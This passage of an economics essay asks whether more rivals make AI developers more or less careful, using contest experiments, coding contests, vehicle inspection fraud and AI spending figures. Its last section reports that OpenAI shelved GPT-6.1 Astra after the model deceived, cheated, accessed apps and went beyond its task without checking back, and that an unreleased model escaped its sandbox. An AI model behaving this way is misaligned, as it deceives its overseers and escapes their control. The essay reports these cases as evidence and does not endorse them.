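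Falling behind had no consistent effect in the larger groups either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

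Such descriptions mattered far more than the number of companies. Across the models tested this way, replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. These results are therefore weak evidence about how AI agents respond to extra rivals, and even weaker evidence about how companies do.

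### Tournaments with two, four or eight players

Older experiments with people give a cleaner comparison of group sizes. In Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), *No guts, no glory*, students in Norway competed in tournaments where the best strategy was to take no risk. Each student started a round with 100 points and could bet any number of them on a gamble that had a 20 percent chance of paying four times the bet and otherwise paid nothing. Whoever had the most points afterwards won a cash prize.

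A student who bets nothing beats a rival who bets something unless the rival's gamble pays off, which happens 20 percent of the time. Betting nothing therefore gives a student an 80 percent chance of winning against one such rival and a 51 percent chance against three. A student who bets more than everyone else generally wins only if the gamble pays off.

Students bet 17.8 points on average in pairs and 36.7 in groups of four. They bet nothing 63 percent of the time in pairs and 28 percent in groups of four. The difference in average bets could have been due to chance in the first round, but it grew as students in pairs learned to stop betting. In the last five rounds, 72 percent of bets in pairs were zero, compared with 31 percent in groups of four. A likely reason is that cautious players win less often against three rivals, so they have fewer opportunities to learn that caution works.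 Losing streaks in the lottery contests of Fallucchi and colleagues seem to have misled players in a similar way.

When Eriksen and Kvaløy told groups of four how many points each round's winner had, the average bet rose to about 50. The other students bet more after seeing a high winning total, which was usually the result of a lucky gamble. AI companies also see their rivals' successes more easily than the risks behind them.

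Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, varied the prize rule as well as the number of players. Each of 178 participants faced 100 closed boxes and decided how many to open. One box held a red chip, which destroyed everything the player had collected and deducted 50 points, and the others held green chips. Some groups competed for a 1,000-point prize in an all-pay contest, where the player with the most green chips won, and others competed for it in a lottery contest. The table shows the average number of boxes opened, which is also the percentage chance of finding the red chip.

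| Prize rule | Players | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 2 | 25 | 36 |
| Lottery | 8 | 38 | 35 |
| Most chips wins | 2 | 45 | 38 |
| Most chips wins | 8 | 61 | 51 |

In theory, extra rivals should raise risk under both rules. A player who finds the red chip mainly loses the chance of winning, which is smaller against seven rivals than against one. In the experiment, extra rivals raised risk only under the rule that the player with the most chips wins. Only six groups of eight played under the lottery rule, but the results are precise enough that a rise as large as predicted is unlikely. The prediction failed mainly because pairs took far more risk than expected.

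Of the two rules, the lottery is closer to a share contest. Spadoni and Potters's results therefore suggest that rivals who divide a market would respond less to entry than rivals in a race where a small lead wins everything.

Evidence from sport is consistent with the all-pay results. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and risk-taking*, studied 130 professional races in biathlon, which combines skiing with rifle shooting. Skiing hard just before shooting saves time but makes a miss more likely. Athletes with one competitor up to five seconds ahead skied the last stretch before the final shooting about 0.2 standard deviations faster than athletes with none. The added risk was small, since skiing one standard deviation faster raised the average number of misses by 6 percent.

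Competition may not explain all of the risk-taking in such experiments. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss had people decide when to stop a project that lost money on average. Participants took risks in a similar pattern even when not competing, so an experiment on rivalry needs a comparison group without rivals.

### A disaster that hits everyone

In the models of AI disaster, the most important feature is that one developer's failure also harms others, but in all these experiments a player's failure hurts only that player. In the AI race experiment with human players, for example, someone who loses to a reckless rival earns the same whether or not the rival then suffers a setback. Players therefore have no reason to fear a rival's accidents, though they do have reason to match its speed.

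Competitors in both experiments also have little to lose. In the AI race, the winner of a nine-round game risks the prize plus about 10 to 20 points of round earnings, a loss ratio of 0.1 to 0.2. In the box experiment, the penalty was 5 percent of the prize. Polborn's result that extra competitors make the outcome safer requires a loss ratio of at least 1, so neither experiment can test it. The prize rules also don't fit a share contest. The AI race divides a few points per round in proportion to speed, but the much larger prize goes to the leader.

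In a simple experiment, each player could receive 100 points and choose a number from 0 to 100. The players would split a prize of another 100 points in proportion to their numbers. A computer would then draw a danger threshold at random between 0 and 100. If the highest number in the group exceeded the threshold, everybody would lose both their share of the prize and their original 100 points, so the highest number would also be the percentage chance of disaster.

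The experimenters would compare groups of two and eight players while keeping the prize at 100. In a second version, players would keep their starting points after a disaster, which reduces the loss ratio from 1 to 0. In the third and fourth versions, each player's number would carry a separate chance of a disaster for the whole group. For players who care only about their average earnings, the predicted chances of disaster are as follows.

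| What a disaster costs each player | What can cause it | 2 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the prize | Highest number | 33% | 47% |
| Share of the prize | Any player's number | 56% | 99% |
| Share and starting points | Highest number | 14% | 9% |
| Share and starting points | Any player's number | 27% | 52% |

Adding players lowers the risk to the group in only one of the four cases. In the last row, the risk rises even though each player chooses 9 in the larger group rather than 14 in the smaller one, so the experimenters would need to report both individual choices and the risk to the group.

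When only the highest number matters, the table gives the safest equilibrium. A group could also get stuck at a higher number, as in Polborn's model. Eight people may find it harder than two to settle on a low number, and an experiment could show whether they manage it.

The same groups could then compete under other prize rules. Awarding the prize by lottery shouldn't change the predictions. Giving it to whoever chose the highest number should push the risk above 95 percent for groups of either size, since choosing one point more than every rival would win the entire prize. If the risk stayed well below that with real players, fear of a shared disaster would be restraining them more than the theory predicts.

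A lone player would show how much risk people take without rivals. Such a player should take almost no risk, and anything more would reflect a taste for gambling or confusion about the rules. Because a disaster hits a whole group at once, the experimenters would have to treat each group as one observation. Running twenty groups of each size in each of the four versions would take 800 participants, fewer than twice the number that Fernández Domingos and Han recruited.

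## Field evidence from coding contests, vehicle inspection and AI developers

Researchers can't assign rivals to real companies at random, but TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, assigned them to programmers almost at random. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examines its online competitions from 2001 to 2007. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder split the entrants, typically several hundred, into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, who competed for rank and sometimes for cash. Software then scored each solution on whether it worked and how fast the programmer had finished it.

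### Fifteen programmers or twenty

TopCoder tried to fill every room, but the number of entrants wasn't always a multiple of 20, and some people registered but didn't show up. As a result, 99 percent of the rooms in the study had between 15 and 20 competitors. The people who didn't show up hadn't seen the problems or the list of rivals, so room size was largely accidental. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem at the same time, adjusting for competitors' skill ratings. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations, all from TopCoder's top division.

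Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points. Rooms averaged 283 points, so going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the average by about 8 percent. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points per competitor, which could be due to chance.

The best score held up because the programmers in a larger room make more attempts in total. Suppose each programmer has a 10 percent chance of finding an unusually good approach. With 15 programmers, the chance that at least one finds it is 79 percent. If five more join and everyone tries less hard, so that each has only a 9 percent chance, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 85 percent.

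This helps only if there is something to search for. TopCoder classified its problems by the fields they drew on, such as geometry or graph theory. About half the problems needed only one field and usually had a standard method. Problems that combined several fields had no obvious method, and their winners were harder to predict. The table shows the estimated change in score for each added competitor.

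| Score | Problems from one field | Problems from several fields |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the room | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best in the room | −5.5 | +2.2 |

The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant for both scores. However, judging by the published standard errors, the 2.2-point increase could easily be zero, so it is safer to conclude that extra rivals lowered the best score on routine problems and did not lower it on uncertain ones.

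Boudreau and colleagues observed scores and inferred effort from them. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so effort means concentration, not hours or money. The share contest formula predicts that effort per person falls by 24 percent when 15 equal rivals become 20, but a programmer who concentrates 24 percent less may not score 24 percent lower. The study therefore supports the direction of the prediction but can't test its size. It also had no rooms with two or three people, where an extra rival should matter most.

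*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, a later correction to the theory that Boudreau and colleagues drew on, shows that highly skilled contestants may instead try harder when others join, because the best rival they have to beat is likely to be better. The TopCoder scores do not show this effect. The 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points per added competitor, more than the median did, although the scoring system may exaggerate the difference because no score can go below zero.

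Research on new kinds of AI is probably more like the uncertain problems than the routine ones. An extra developer could then bring a breakthrough closer even if all the others put in less effort. More independent attempts also make it more likely that someone tries a dangerous approach.

### Vehicle inspections in New York

Garages that test cars for pollution can do much more harm by being lenient than TopCoder's programmers could by trying less hard. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private inspection stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so a station can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and the repair work that a loyal customer brings is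 worth far more than the test.

For each station, the researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and found 1.6 on average. They then compared pass rates while controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the local area. One more nearby station raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so an extra competitor turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor had roughly three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

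The researchers roughly estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a neighbor. They estimate that the extra pollution was equivalent to that of about a million cars, because the worst vehicles emit much more than the average one.

Stations cluster where there are many drivers, and those drivers may own better cars. Bennett and colleagues tested for such explanations with several comparisons. One used the 442 stations that police departments, universities and utilities run for their own vehicles. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

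Another comparison uses a difference in the test rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets several indicators that take time to become ready again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two indicators unready, while newer cars can have only one, so erasing the codes works better on the older cars. The table gives the change in the pass rate for each added competitor, in percentage points.

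| Group | Change per added competitor |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.254 |
| Model year 2001 or later | −0.003 |
| Established stations | +0.073 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | −0.062 |

The effect appears where cheating is easy and where customers are likely to leave. Luxury car owners are less likely than other drivers to switch stations when there are competitors nearby, and the negative figure for them could be due to chance. New stations responded to competition four times as strongly as established ones. With no competitors nearby, however, new stations were stricter than established ones, so they weren't inherently lenient.

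Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove causation, because stations choose where to open. The comparison by model year isn't conclusive either, because older cars fail more often, which leaves more room for any influence on pass rates to show up. Still, an explanation other than competition would have to apply to older cars, new stations and ordinary drivers but not to the stations without customers.

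### How far a garage resembles an AI developer

A driver whose car pollutes too much wants the inspector to pass it anyway, and most of the harm falls on other people who breathe the air. An AI company's customers, by contrast, usually want its product to be safe, at least for themselves. A business that buys an AI agent doesn't want the agent to delete its files or lie about having finished a task. Competition for such customers could make a developer more careful.

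Customers may also want things that are risky for others. An agent that works for hours without asking permission is more useful than one that keeps stopping to ask, and a model with few restrictions appeals to people who dislike refusals. If the harm from either falls on other people, the developer is in much the same position as the garage.

The garages also had almost nothing to lose from the pollution itself. Their loss ratio was therefore close to zero, where the share-contest calculations predict that entry raises risk under all the disaster rules. The garages could lose their licences, but in 2010 the state revoked only 66 and suspended 109. The New York results fit the theory for harms that fall on outsiders. They can't show how companies would behave if they expected to suffer in a catastrophe themselves, the case in which Polborn finds that extra rivals bring restraint.

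An inspection station might be more like a firm that developers pay to evaluate their models than like a developer. If developers could choose among many evaluators, they could shop for a lenient one, as the drivers did. An evaluator that didn't depend on repeat business would resemble the stations that test only their own fleets.

Carmakers also resemble AI developers in designing the product that causes the harm. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used emissions measured on the road, where software that detects laboratory tests can't hide them. The study linked fiercer competition to more cheating, whether competition was measured by a company's market share or by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. This makes it seem less likely that the New York result occurs only when prices are fixed.

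But Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms need not be prone to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by finding niches. For example, an AI company that specialized in careful systems for hospitals would have less reason to copy a reckless maker of general chatbots.

### How many AI developers compete, and for what

Applying this to AI requires counting the rivals, and the count depends on how far behind a company can be and still matter. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's newest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months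 behind the leading closed models in early December. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind.

So three developers are at the front, at least four are within three months of it, and at least five are within six months. The choice of cutoff matters because, in a share contest with a fixed prize, equal rivals each spend 28 percent less when there are five of them than when there are three.

Test scores are also a poor guide to how revenue is divided, which is what a share contest models. Revenue is hard to compare because the companies earn it in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and access to their models, while Google also uses AI to improve its search engine and office software, and Meta uses it to sell advertising. A count of users would treat a person who asks a free chatbot for a recipe the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents.

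Counting rivals is misleading when their market shares are unequal. In a contest among four equal firms that each value the prize at 100, each firm spends 18.75. If an equally strong fifth firm enters, each incumbent cuts its spending by 15 percent. If the newcomer is weaker and wins only 5 percent of the market, each incumbent cuts its spending by about 3 percent. In this model, several small developers could therefore enter without much effect on the leaders' spending.

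### Spending per firm and the size of the prize

With a fixed prize, going from four equal rivals to six should cut each one's effort by 26 percent, from 18.75 to 13.9 for a prize of 100. Total effort should rise from 75 to 83.3. The prize would have to grow by 35 percent for each of the original four to keep up the same effort.

Actual spending has moved the other way. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) gives their updated plans for 2026 as about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These plans total up to $740 billion, 80 percent more than in 2025.

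If all this spending were effort in a share contest and the number of rivals stayed the same, the prize would have had to grow by 80 percent in a year. If the number of equal rivals had also risen from four to six, the prize would have had to reach about 2.4 times its original value. Either increase is possible, because investors' expectations of what AI will earn can change quickly. The figures rule out a share contest with a fixed prize and fixed decisiveness, though hardly anyone would have assumed a fixed prize. They don't contradict the prediction that entry reduces each firm's effort when the prize stays the same.

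Other explanations fit a one-year rise in total spending equally well. In Lee and Wilde's patent race, each firm spends faster when rivals enter, even though the reward is fixed. Spending would also rise if the contest had become more decisive because customers were quicker to switch to whichever model was slightly better.

Much of the spending isn't effort in the contest. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to other businesses, and Amazon's budget also pays for warehouses. Suppose 60 percent of the $410 billion served such purposes and the rest went into competing on AI. Competitive effort could then have fallen by 26 percent only if the other spending had grown two and a half times in one year. That seems like a lot, so cloud customers alone probably don't explain the increase.

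Part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's effort also appears in the budgets of their competitors, because they rent much of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A table of capital spending by company therefore shows who owns the data centers but omits OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

Some of a larger budget pays for safety, so danger need not rise in proportion to spending. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A company that adopted such monitoring and kept its research at the same level would need more chips, which would look from outside like a more intense race.

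### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Decisions about individual models show caution more directly than budgets do. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

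Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. By delaying the model, OpenAI temporarily gave up a feature that customers pay for and that would have helped it compete. We would not expect this if rivalry always overrode caution.

The delay was fairly short. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model's successor, seven weeks later, on 17 November. Google released four models in about the same period, according to Artificial Analysis, so even a seven-week delay gave a rival time to release new models. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

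OpenAI had also slowed down earlier, in August, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, traces the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests.

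Competition among several strong developers didn't prevent caution in this one decision. We can't conclude that it encouraged caution, because the number of rivals didn't change when OpenAI made its choice, and nobody knows what it would have done with two rivals or ten.

Many other things did change. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. AI executives were due to meet the president the day after the September announcement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that employees had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings. Any of these could have made OpenAI more careful without any change in its set of competitors.

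The delay may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so it still had a new product to sell. Siddiqui reports that demand for that product was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of chips gains less from launching another popular model.

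*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a company post arguing that a lab can fall behind by holding back alone. The post describes OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation as a competitive sacrifice. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs. These statements are consistent with the models in which firms would like to slow down together, but a company that wanted credit for its caution, or common rules for its rivals, would say the same.

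Even a perfect record of this one decision would be weak evidence. If one theory implies that a developer with five strong rivals shelves a model like this 40 percent of the time, and another implies 60 percent, a single shelving is 1.5 times as likely under the second theory, which is only slight evidence for it. News coverage also skews the sample, because the press reports canceled launches but not worrying test results that companies quietly overlook.

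Researchers would need data on many release decisions from several companies, including decisions that attracted no attention, and the test results managers had at the time. They would also need a comparison group that cannot lose customers to rivals, like New York's fleet stations. Models that a company builds only for its own staff could serve this purpose. If standards slipped after a new competitor entered, but only for the models on sale and not for the internal ones, competition would be a much more likely cause than a change in the law or in industry attitudes.
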